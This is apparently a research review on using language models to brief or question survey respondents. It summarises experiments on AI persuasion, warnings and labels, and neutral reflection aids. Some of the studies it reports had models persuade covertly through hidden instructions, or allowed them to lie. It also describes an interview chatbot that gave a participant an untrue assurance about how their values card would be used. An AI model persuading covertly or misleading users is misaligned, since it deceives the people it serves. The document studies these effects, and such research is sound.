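# Language model briefings and dialogues before surveys: reflection, persuasion and the scoring of models

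## Why a survey might put a language model between the question and the answer

Most surveys record the answers people give without preparation. Some survey researchers and AI researchers have proposed that respondents first read a text written by a language model (the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude), discuss the issue with the model, or answer its questions about their reasons. A *reflection aid* is anything researchers give respondents before they answer, in the hope of a more considered answer. The *unaided answer* is the one a person gives without the aid. The *aided answer* is the one the same person, or a comparable one, gives after receiving it.

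Pollsters have wanted considered answers for a long time. The Deliberative Poll surveys a random sample of people before and after they read balanced materials, discuss them in small groups and question experts. AI researchers have a newer reason to want considered answers. To find out whether a model's values resemble people's, they usually give the model survey questions and compare its replies with average human answers, called the *reference answers*. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) examines the weaknesses of this practice. *AlignSurvey* (2025), a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models), takes its reference answers from large social surveys, and general-purpose models such as GPT-4o matched only about a third of those from the General Social Survey. Such a mismatch counts against a model only if the human answers are the right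 standard.

### What a ten-second answer contains

A respondent can read and answer in ten seconds a question about whether the United States spends too much, too little or about the right amount on foreign aid. In KFF's *Health Tracking Poll February 2025* (2025), a survey of 1,322 adults by an American health policy organisation, 58% said the country was spending too much. On average, respondents believed that foreign aid took up 26% of the federal budget, when the true figure was about 1%. After they heard the true figure, the share saying "too much" fell to 34%. A model that answered "too much" would have matched the majority before respondents heard the figure, but only about a third of them afterwards.

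People also change their answers when they have learned nothing new. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, asked people the same two-option question twice within one survey, with a few other questions in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% gave a different answer the second time. Respondents who spent two seconds on the question were no more consistent than if they had answered at random. The share who changed their answer fell as people took longer, up to about ten seconds, and then stayed at 22%.

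People's answers to moral questions are not much more stable. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants changed their answer to an identical case 6–20% of the time, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. An earlier study by Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, found that participants changed their answers to controversial cases 10–18% of the time over ten sessions in two weeks. This instability matters for AI because developers train models on such choices. When Keswani, Cousins and colleagues trained a separate model to predict each participant's choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one.

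Researchers have long disagreed about why people's survey answers waver, and the reason affects how much a reflection aid could help. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many respondents have no real opinion on the issue. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, held that people have conflicting considerations and answer from whichever ones come to mind. If that is right, an aid that brings more of these considerations to mind at once should make their answers more stable. Jenke and King think neither account explains most of the instability, and they attribute much of it to randomness in human judgment. In eight experiments, they told people the odds that one candidate would be better for them than the other, and about half still did not consistently choose the candidate more likely to be better for them. If Jenke and King are right,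 some instability would remain after any briefing.

Random changes in people's answers do not simply average out in a large sample. Suppose 80% of people would say yes on reflection, and every answer has the same 13% chance of coming out the wrong way. Two askings would then disagree about 23% of the time, much as Jenke and King found, and the survey would report 72% yes instead of 80%. Still, errors like the one about the foreign aid budget are probably a better reason to use reflection aids, because most people are wrong in the same direction and a single fact can correct them.

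### Reflective judgment

The standard for these proposals is *reflective judgment*, meaning the answer a person would give after adequate information, reasoning and time, by a process they would accept. Nobody can observe it directly, so an aided answer is at best an estimate of it, and possibly a worse one than the unaided answer.

A later answer is not necessarily the more reflective one. Some of Keswani and colleagues' participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired, and their choices alone are not enough to tell which. The researchers conclude that whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one or neither depends on why the preference changed. The last clause of the definition addresses a separate concern, that people may disown an answer if they discover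 that someone picked the evidence to sway them, even if every item was true.

Reflective judgment also doesn't require people to agree. In *Budgetary Illusions*, Goldberg and Woodworth (2026) looked at respondents who said that the United States spends too much on foreign aid and then learned the 1% figure. In 2025, 62% of the Republicans and 34% of the Democrats in this group kept their view. Some may have ignored the figure, but others may think that 1% is too much, which is a value judgment that a budget figure can't refute.

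### Three kinds of aid, and the model told to persuade

A *briefing* is a fixed text of facts and arguments that the respondent reads and cannot reply to. Researchers can write one without a language model, as they did for the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Foreign Aid* (2025). Experts reviewed that briefing for accuracy and balance, and respondents rated strong arguments on both sides before making a recommendation. A model could draft such texts quickly for any question, but somebody still has to decide what goes in, and a text that describes only accomplishments starts to become campaign material. In a poll of 2,022 voters for the Rockefeller Foundation (2026), support rose from 54% to 70% after respondents heard the 1% figure together with an account of what aid had accomplished, according to Citizen Digital's *A year after USAID shutdown, Americans still back foreign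 development aid*. The Program for Public Consultation's respondents also read that waste and corruption keep most aid from the people who need it, and three in four found that convincing.

A *discussion partner* is a model that talks an issue through with the respondent without being instructed to persuade them to take a side. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had people discuss policy proposals with such a chatbot, sending it two to ten messages. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) set stricter rules in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. Their "thinking partner" could raise considerations about a personal dilemma but could not recommend an action, advocate any value or settle the matter. Even under these rules, the model chooses which considerations to raise and how much space to give each.

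A *Socratic questioner* is a model instructed to ask for the respondent's reasons and probe them without giving its own answer. On foreign aid, it might ask what share of the budget the respondent thinks goes abroad, what share would be right, and why. It would not supply the 1% figure, so it can expose a gap in someone's reasoning but leave a false belief uncorrected.

Most experiments so far have instead used a *directed model*, which is instructed to move respondents towards a position that the researchers chose in advance. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), researchers told the model that its only goal was to get participants to select its answer, and allowed it to lie. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used milder instructions, under which the model had to persuade with facts and evidence while concealing that persuasion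 was the goal. The well-known experiment in which dialogues with a chatbot lowered belief in conspiracy theories also used a directed model.

Models instructed to change people's views show how much a conversation can do so, but they are weak evidence about what a neutral aid would do. Respondents may not be able to tell the two apart. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), participants rated a chatbot instructed to shift their moral judgments about as likeable and convincing as a control chatbot.

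### Four routes to the same changed answer

Suppose a respondent says the United States spends too much on foreign aid, talks to a model for ten minutes, and then says the amount is about right. The respondent may have thought aid took a fifth of the budget and learned that it took a hundredth, so their old objection no longer applied.

Or they may have noticed an inconsistency in their own views, with no new fact at all. Asked about programmes one at a time, they find that they would not cut disaster relief, or disease control, or schooling, and it dawns on them that they have just defended most of a total they called too high. This is a realistic case. The Program for Public Consultation found majorities for keeping or raising spending on each of six kinds of aid, in the same month in which most of KFF's respondents called the total excessive. (The samples differed, and only the first had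 read a briefing.)

The respondent may instead have deferred to the model, which described current spending as reasonable and seemed to know the subject. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating AI systems as human, discusses work by Shaw and Nave on "cognitive surrender", their term for adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. In their research, faulty advice made people less accurate than they were without AI, yet consulting the AI made them more confident. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with access to AI advice were less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and accurate answers were rewarded.

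The last possibility is that the respondent's opinion has not changed and they are being agreeable. *Experimenter demand effects* occur when participants guess what the researchers are looking for and answer accordingly. The surveys that Goldberg and Woodworth compiled may have this problem, because the follow-up question was whether respondents would revise their view in light of the 1% figure, which comes close to telling them the expected answer.

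Demand effects are usually small, though. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) signalled to participants in 11 standard tasks what the researchers hoped to see, and estimated bounds that averaged 0.13 standard deviations. Mummolo and Peterson, in *Demand effects in survey experiments*, tested more than 12,000 participants and argue that online survey experiments are fairly robust to demand effects. Both studies concern the wish to please a researcher, and it is less clear whether the wish to please a friendly chatbot is equally weak.

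All four respondents choose the same answer, so researchers cannot tell from an average shift in opinion how much came from learning and how much from deference.

### How experiments measure the change

The simplest measure is a before-and-after rating. Respondents place themselves on a scale, often 0–10 or 0–100, receive the aid, and then rate again. When the outcome is the share of people giving some answer, researchers report the change in *percentage points*. The fall from 58% to 34% in KFF's poll is 24 points. It is also a 41% drop relative to the starting share, which sounds like a larger effect.

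A before-and-after difference combines the effect of the aid with everything else that happens between the two ratings, including second thoughts and the random switching that Jenke and King measured. To separate them, researchers randomly assign some participants to a *control group*, which goes through the same procedure without the ingredient being tested, and subtract that group's change from the other group's. Hewitt and colleagues had their control group chat with the same models about travel, so the comparison separates the effect of discussing the policy from that of using a chatbot. The control group of Rahman and colleagues read a fixed text of AI-written considerations about the same dilemma, which this report would call a briefing. Their comparison therefore measures what conversation adds to reading, but does not measure any shift that both produce.

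Because studies use different scales, researchers convert results into an *effect size*, which is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely people's ratings spread around the average. Suppose the aided group moves from 5.0 to 5.9 on a 0–10 scale and the control group moves from 5.0 to 5.1. The aid accounts for 0.8 points of the aided group's rise. If the standard deviation is 2.5, the effect size is 0.8 / 2.5 = 0.32. If the ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would move a person from the middle of the distribution to about the 63rd percentile.

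A shift of a given number of points is a larger effect when people's scores differ less to begin with. Rahman and colleagues found shifts of 0.31–0.43 points on a six-point scale of personal values, which amounted to effect sizes of 0.37–0.51 because participants' scores were close together. Effect sizes also allow rough comparisons across studies, for example with the 0.13 that de Quidt and colleagues give for demand effects.

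*Retention* is the share of the immediate change that remains at a later follow-up. If the 0.8-point difference has shrunk to 0.2 a month later, retention is 25%. In Rahman and colleagues' study, the shift had almost vanished by the next task in the same session. High retention rules out a passing mood but doesn't show that people reflected, since they can also hold on to a false claim for months.

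Two questions recur in research that uses these measures. When an answer changes after a briefing or a conversation, has the person reflected, or has the model persuaded them? Can researchers fairly score a model against aided answers that a model, perhaps the same one, helped to shape?

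## Proposals for models that brief or question respondents

Proposals for having a language model brief or question people before they answer a survey question differ mainly in what the model may say and what the respondent submits. Depending on the proposal, the respondent submits an ordinary survey answer, a choice made on the model's advice, or a statement of values that the model wrote. Some proposals come from survey and AI research, and others come from moral philosophers who wanted to improve people's judgment and did not have surveys in mind.

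### Briefings for a citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly brings together randomly chosen residents to study an issue and make recommendations. Members read briefing material, discuss it and then vote. Mowbray's *How AI could help citizens' assemblies make well-informed decisions* describes research at the University of Bath on using ChatGPT to write that material. Mowbray asked the model to write briefings on topics including assisted dying, and judged the results.

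The briefings gave a balanced summary of the main ethical and legal considerations in plain language. They contained no case studies, specific examples or personal testimony, which Mowbray considers a particular weakness because assembly members typically deliberate by telling stories from their own lives. But adding testimony would create another problem, because one account of a painful death, or of a parent who felt pressed to die, could influence respondents more than a page of argument.

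ChatGPT also cited sources that did not exist, although Mowbray's published example is a poor one, because the UK government did publish a Net Zero Strategy in October 2021. Researchers can catch invented references by looking them up. They may find it harder to notice the model's tendency to agree with the stance of the prompt, which Mowbray also reports. For example, a researcher who asks for "the risks of assisted dying" will probably get a competent text about risks.

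No assembly used these briefings, so the research can't tell us whether they would have changed anyone's answer.

### Interviews that write up a person's values

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) give the model a larger role. They wanted to collect values that developers could use to train AI systems, and they thought slogans and one-word values such as "freedom" were too vague for that. They define a value as a criterion that people use in choosing and that matters to them for its own sake. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may want a place that allows an intimate conversation, which reflects a value, while checking that it is open is only a practical criterion.

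Their procedure has five steps:

1. The participant picks one of three questions that a user might put to ChatGPT. One comes from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from a parent whose son refuses to do his homework, and one asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used. The participant writes what a good reply should consider.
2. GPT-4, a model made by OpenAI, asks follow-up questions. If the participant offers a slogan or a rule, it can ask what good thing the rule protects. It can also ask for a story from the participant's life, or what someone they admire would pay attention to.
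3. The model turns the conversation into a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. The participant can ask for changes. If the system already holds a card that it judges equivalent, the participant sees that one instead, although it came from another person's interview.
4. GPT-4 writes stories in which a fictional person moves from one value to another. The participant reads three and says whether the person became wiser.
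5. The software links two values when a majority agrees that one is wiser in a given context. It then ranks the values with PageRank, an algorithm first used to rank web pages.

The 500 participants were representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation, and half finished within 15 minutes. They produced 85 distinct values and 100 links. Of the participants, 97% arrived at a card, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position. About 70% said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75% said they had gained respect for the other participants. People who began with an ideological statement were as satisfied as everyone else.

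These ratings measure satisfaction, and people may approve a well-written card that they would never have written themselves. A card can differ greatly from what the participant said, as in one conversation that Klingefjord and colleagues publish in full. The participant began by saying that abortion is murder, because life is sacred and the baby feels pain and has a soul. The chatbot then asked six rounds of questions about the participant's faith and past decisions. Under the resulting card, "Religious Adherence", ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The card left out the claims about murder, pain and the soul. It also included feelings of "loyalty and blessing", which had not come up in the conversation. Either the model added them or they came from someone else's card.

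The participant objected that the card should apply only to Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate the participant's own. The chatbot replied that the card would guide only its conversations with this participant. This was untrue because the study was building a shared guide for a model everyone would use. The participant objected again and finally accepted the card "but only with fellow Christians". The chatbot thanked the participant and ended the interview without revising the card.

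Klingefjord and colleagues present this conversation as a success because it reached a personal value behind an ideological statement. They have a point, since the participant recalled once thinking they were pregnant and said they would have had an abortion at the time, which a yes-or-no question would never have recorded. But the card doesn't express the participant's original view. A user whose religion permits abortion would get opposite advice from the participant and the card. Researchers could estimate the model's contribution by having two different models write cards from the same conversation. If participants readily approved both cards even when they contradicted each other, their approval would be weak evidence that a card represents their views.

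The stories in step 4 give the model even more influence, because the researchers designed them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. In one, a person who valued discipline comes to see that curiosity can drive achievement more strongly. One can easily imagine the reverse, in which someone with many interests and no finished projects learns the value of discipline. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that model bias can affect the stories and that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. Until participants see stories in both directions, some of their agreement about which value is wiser may be due to the storytelling.

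Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, gave the model a much smaller role. OpenAI models interviewed people in Germany about migration, by voice or text, and the 571 respondents then filled in a standard questionnaire. The researchers told the models to stay neutral, take no position and ask follow-up questions that did not steer. Respondents gave their views in their own words, and the models did not write them up.

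The interview was meant to record how people already think. Two people with the same score on a migration scale may have quite different reasons, such as a housing shortage or a norm absorbed from their family. But the interview came before the questionnaire, so the questionnaire answers were aided, whether or not the researchers intended this. The researchers also found that their instructions did not work well with a newer model, GPT-5. The interviewer lost focus and asked too many questions, so they went back to GPT-4o. Researchers who have checked an aid for neutrality would presumably need to check it again whenever they change the model.

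### The moral advisor and the Socratic assistant

Philosophers had debated similar designs before ChatGPT. *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposed software that gives moral advice based on the user's own values. The user states those values, or answers questions from which the software infers them. The software gathers the relevant facts and recommends the option that fits best, or a ranked list, and the user decides whether to follow the advice. Someone who cares about animal welfare might ask it where to eat.

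This advisor is modelled on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imagined judge who knows all the facts, has no stake in the outcome and is unmoved by emotion. Unlike Firth's observer, the advisor takes its moral standards from the user. Experts would still set limits, such as a ban on advice about killing, which would probably also rule out advice on assisted dying. Experts could also supply whole sets of principles, so that a Catholic could choose a Catholic version.

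Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, have two objections to an AI advisor that bases its recommendations on the user's values. The first is that the user is too passive. Once the values are in place, the user only has to accept or reject the recommendation, and doesn't need to understand how it follows from the values. If the machine broke down, the user might decide no better than before. The second is that the advisor doesn't encourage the user to question those values.

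Giubilini and Savulescu had partly anticipated the second objection. They expected the advisor to give some unwelcome advice, which would make people think again. A committed utilitarian (someone who believes in doing the most good for everyone, impartially) who is told to give half their income to charity might decide to give a third instead, or conclude that utilitarianism is too demanding. This seems right, but only when people dislike the advice. Someone who gets advice they like has no particular reason to reconsider, and a survey would then record an answer that the software had worked out.

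In Lara and Deckers' alternative, the user proposes a solution, the assistant questions it, and the user makes the final decision, which may differ from the original proposal. The assistant would check factual claims, ask what key terms mean, look for faulty logic and compare the user's judgment with established ethical theories and common opinion. It would also warn users who were too tired or hungry to think well, and advise them on how to carry out their decision.

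This assistant would do more than a strictly Socratic questioner, because it would also correct factual errors, such as a wrong figure for the foreign aid budget. The model would therefore select which beliefs to correct. Some of the sample questions are verdicts phrased as questions, such as "Are you aware that your assertion has no scientific basis?" Another, about whether the user knows that their value is not a common one, sounds more like social pressure than a request for reasons.

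Lara and Deckers wanted the assistant to favour no particular values or ethical theory. Lara (2021) develops the idea in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, where the assistant, called SocrAI, would insist on consistency, clear concepts and factual accuracy without promoting any view about what is right. Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, doubt that even this is neutral. They think emphasising logical rigour may favour theories on which moral judgments can be true or false, and leave too little room for emotion. A respondent who opposes assisted dying out of horror but cannot give an argument would do badly under such questioning, and whether they should is itself a moral question.

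Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, reject the aim of neutrality. They point out that Socrates had a point of view, and they propose several AI conversation partners with openly different views, such as a virtual Epictetus and a virtual Confucius, who would argue with the user and with each other. This would let survey respondents know where each argument came from. Someone would still have to choose the conversation partners, and a respondent with ten minutes could hear from only a few of them.

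Lara and Deckers also expected their assistant to be more persuasive than a human adviser, partly because users would feel that the conclusion was their own. This is a difficulty because, although one would hope to find that feeling after real reflection, skilled persuasion can produce it too. They also suggested matching the assistant's language to the user's personality to increase trust. Lara later rejected such techniques because emotional affinity could make users dependent or easier to manipulate, and also ruled out giving the assistant a human or animal form. This later position suits a reflection aid better.

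### What researchers have built

Klingefjord et al. and Wuttke et al. built working systems and tried them on hundreds of people. The moral advisor exists mostly in fragments, such as an app that finds restaurants with vegan, vegetarian or humanely raised food. In September 2026, Kim and Ahn reported a much fuller version in *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, in which several language models explore principles, raise counterarguments and weigh them. They compared four designs over 500 runs each. Spreading the reasoning across several models raised the scores for justifying the advice, but the system's own models did the scoring. Kim and Ahn call the advisor's benefit to human judgment a hypothesis.

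The Socratic assistant has forerunners in teaching software. Lara and Deckers describe a program about Dax Cowart, a severely burned man who asked doctors to stop treating him. It showed interviews with Cowart, his mother, his doctor and others, periodically asked students whether to grant his request, and then offered information that might change their minds. An interview in Nautilus reported that nobody had developed SocrAI commercially, although some companies had contacted Lara. In 2021 Lara still described talking with virtual assistants as slow and at times ineffective. Chatbots have since overcome these problems, and in several recent trials researchers have turned an ordinary chatbot into a rough Socratic questioner with a page of instructions.

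Two of the later ideas, Volkman and Gabriels' panel and Giubilini and colleagues' advisor, remain proposals. Giubilini and colleagues would train the advisor on a person's writings and past choices so that it could follow that person's values as they change.

### One question, three aids

Suppose a survey asks whether the law should let doctors help terminally ill adults die at their own request. A respondent, answering unaided, says no because sick people might feel pressure from their families. Below, the verbs *selects*, *orders* and *words* mark the model's decisions.

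To write a briefing on assisted dying, the model selects the considerations, perhaps personal freedom, relief of suffering, pressure on vulnerable people and the quality of end-of-life care. It decides their order, and starting with freedom makes the others look like exceptions to freedom. It also chooses whether to call the subject "assisted dying" or "assisted suicide". Every respondent reads the same text before answering, so critics can inspect all of these decisions before the survey starts.

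In an open discussion, the respondent mentions family pressure. The model *selects* a reply, which could describe safeguards such as a second doctor's approval or explain why pressure is hard to detect. It *orders* the conversation by moving on to suffering before the respondent has finished with pressure. Then it *words* a summary in which the respondent supports the idea in principle but wants strong safeguards. The respondent never said that, but it sounds reasonable, and they may go on to answer yes. Another respondent with the same worry could have a quite different conversation.

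A Socratic questioner chooses which reason to probe. It might ask whether the respondent would still object if safeguards ruled out all pressure, and then whether patients should be free to refuse life support, where families can also apply pressure. Each answer makes it harder to keep saying no. If the respondent began with yes, the model could instead ask how many pressured deaths would be too many, which would push them towards no. The model also chooses the order and wording of its questions, and "ruled out all pressure" assumes something that no law can guarantee. The respondent then gives a final answer in their own words.

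The table lists these decisions, together with two that arise at the end of a conversation, and suggests a check for each.

| What the model decides | Where it matters most | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts and arguments to include | Briefing, discussion | Have experts from both sides review the text or a sample of conversations |
| What comes first, and how much space it gets | Briefing, discussion | Reverse the order for half the respondents |
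| What to call things | All three | Use the other side's terms for half the respondents |
| Which of the respondent's reasons to challenge | Discussion, Socratic exchange | Count challenges to yes and no answers separately |
| When to stop | Discussion, Socratic exchange | Fix the number of turns in advance |
| How to write up the respondent's view | Discussion, value interview | Have respondents write their own version first |

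Researchers need to apply these checks to whole conversations, because the opening may reveal little. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* instructed its model to begin by restating an event without judgment and asking for the user's reasons, as a Socratic questioner would. The model later offered considerations that favoured one side, but it was instructed not to tell users outright to change their rating.

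## Experiments with models told to change factual and political beliefs

Experiments with models told to change people's beliefs give the best measurements so far of how far a short conversation can move an answer and how long the change lasts, although such models are of no use in a survey meant to collect considered answers.

### Conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that had led them to it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one sentence, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. The researchers excluded anyone who rated theirs below 50 and analysed 2,190 believers.

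The believers, who all knew they were talking to an AI, then had a three-round written conversation with the model. It took a little over eight minutes on average. In the treatment group, the model received the participant's reasons and rating and was instructed to "very effectively persuade" them that the theory was wrong. The control group talked to the model about the American medical system, whether they preferred dogs or cats, or their experiences with firefighters.

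In the first study, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, and in the second by 12.3 points more. Believers lost about a fifth of their initial confidence. Just over a quarter of the treated participants in the first study ended up below the midpoint, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The researchers contacted participants again after ten days and after two months and found no detectable return to the old belief. About 14% did not complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had gone back to their starting rating, the average effect would still have been 12.7 points. Belief in other conspiracy theories, which the conversation had not addressed, also fell by about 3 points, and most of that drop remained two months later.

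A professional fact-checker rated 128 of the model's claims from a sample of conversations and found 127 true, one misleading and none false. A few participants (1.2%) had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, a secret CIA programme of mind-control experiments. The model did not lower belief in these, but the estimate is very imprecise because the group was so small.

This is about the most favourable case for a directed model. The researchers chose the position in advance, but both the position and the facts in the conversations were nearly always true. Participants who gave up a theory therefore probably moved towards their reflective judgment. Most policy questions in a survey have no known correct answer, and a model that argues for one side may move people away from their reflective judgment just as easily.

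### Political opinions and the number of claims

The largest set of political experiments is in Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They instructed 19 models to argue for assigned positions on 707 British political issues, and 76,977 adults in the UK took part. Participants rated their agreement with a position before and after the conversation. They could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges, which took nine minutes.

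Some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive text by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, in effect a one-sided briefing. Conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 2.9 points (41%) more than its text did, and conversation with GPT-4.5 moved it 3.6 points (52%) more. These figures imply that the texts alone moved people by about seven points, roughly two-thirds of what the conversations achieved, so even a fixed briefing can sway people a good deal. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of talking back and forth, because a nine-minute conversation contains much more material than 200 words.

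Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues then looked for what made a model more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the person, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point on average. Training a model with ten times the computing power added about 1.6 points. Later training, in which a developer shapes how the model responds, could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points.

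Supplying a lot of facts and evidence was the most effective of eight styles of argument. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told simply to be as persuasive as it could. Two techniques from political psychology did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences. Across the styles, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

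A second model, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, judged 81% of the claims accurate overall. But for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the most persuasive model in the experiments, accuracy fell from 78% under other instructions to 62% when it was told to concentrate on information. Perhaps a model that has to keep producing claims for one side eventually runs short of accurate ones. The falsehoods don't seem to have made the arguments persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its inaccurate claims became slightly more common but it did not become more persuasive.

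One month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36% of the immediate change in one set of conversations and 42% in another. In the conspiracy experiment, by contrast, most of the change lasted.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with human persuaders, who included 132 ordinary members of the public, 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament, 19 professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to a control conversation, and the models moved it by 4.6 points more.

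The researchers coached 43 of the debaters by showing them their old transcripts, how far each conversation had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written in their place. Their results improved by one point, which could easily be chance. The AI sent replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its effect fell from about 14 points to under 10, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

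The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. This correlation does not establish that the claims themselves caused the persuasion, because the slower AI also differed in other ways. Participants were also very poor at noticing errors, which is more worrying for surveys. Their sense that the other party had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were wrong.

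Capping the length of a model's replies would therefore be a simple way to limit its influence on survey respondents. The drawback is that participants who talked to the slower AI also said they had learned less. Someone other than the respondents would still have to check the model's claims, since respondents can't be relied on to catch false ones.

In September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversation, 2,782 of the participants rated their opinions again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

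A change in a survey answer may also be a poor predictor of what a person will do. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models try to persuade people to sign real petitions. In the second of two studies, the conversations raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points. But the kinds of conversation that most increased support for a petition did not produce the most signatures. Supplying information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting people to sign. Because one study had only 15 versions of the conversation and the other had eight, the researchers could have missed a modest relationship between a version's effect on support and its effect on signing, but they probably would have detected a strong one.

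### Eight weeks in passing, or one conversation

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to have a conversation they might never have started themselves. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and other familiar features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After giving people four weeks to get used to it, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

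One group kept using the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks. In the second group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever it could do so naturally in a conversation. The third group used the ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then, during the final survey, had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

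The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. When the researchers treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote, the covert arguments shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, which they could not distinguish from zero, and the conversation shifted it by 21 percentage points.

The covert chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added an economic news story and suggested economic topics to create more openings. Rarity was only part of the reason, because Velez and colleagues estimate that the arguments moved even the people who received them by only 0.068 standard deviations. A remark or two about basic income in a conversation about household bills is much weaker than a conversation entirely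 about basic income. Sentences naming the policy totaled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 per open conversation.

A reflection aid before a survey question closely resembles the open conversation. The researchers set the topic, the fee keeps respondents there, and the model has their attention for several minutes. The question then comes immediately afterwards, before any of the effect has faded. The experiment offers a hint that this timing matters. The covert arguments seemed to have more effect on people whose conversations had offered an opening within a day of the final survey than on those with one in the previous week. (People's own use of the chatbot determined who was in these groups, so other differences between them could be responsible.)

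A neutral aid would not be instructed to persuade, so the 21 points are not a forecast of its effect. But the covert chatbot's weak effect is little reassurance for survey researchers, because the conditions that kept it weak would be absent from their own surveys.

### Warnings and labels

An easy safeguard would be to tell respondents about the language model they are dealing with. Experiments on this have produced conflicting results, partly because they tested different messages in different settings.

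The most encouraging result comes from *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), in which a short warning before the conversation cut the change in opinion by about 48%. The warning, shown to some of the 3,208 American participants, said that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that someone may have prompted the models to persuade or to emphasise one side. The models then argued about housing policy or one of 15 other political questions, usually against the participant's original view. Telling people which side the model would argue for made no detectable further difference. Participants' general trust in AI did not fall significantly.

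The percentage sounds more impressive than the change in points, which was about two on a 100-point scale. But the percentage may also understate how much the warning protected people. The model nearly always argued against the person's first answer, so some of the before-and-after change may have been ordinary drift back towards the middle, which no warning would prevent.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, used a more partisan warning. ChatGPT talked to 2,144 Americans about an economic misconception they held, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. It was instructed to persuade them, truthfully, of the view most academic economists share. Some participants first read that its training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief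 executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. It reduced persuasion by 28%, and the share of firm believers who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%. These participants also wrote more and argued back more, so they seem to have resisted the model rather than stopped paying attention.

The warning did some harm here, because the model was correcting mistakes and the people who distrusted it kept more of theirs. A warning in a survey could likewise stop respondents from learning from an accurate model, though it could also protect them from a slanted one. A warning specifically about errors might work better. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, found that people doing a medical task followed fewer incorrect AI suggestions when the researchers emphasised the system's risk of error rather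 than its accuracy.

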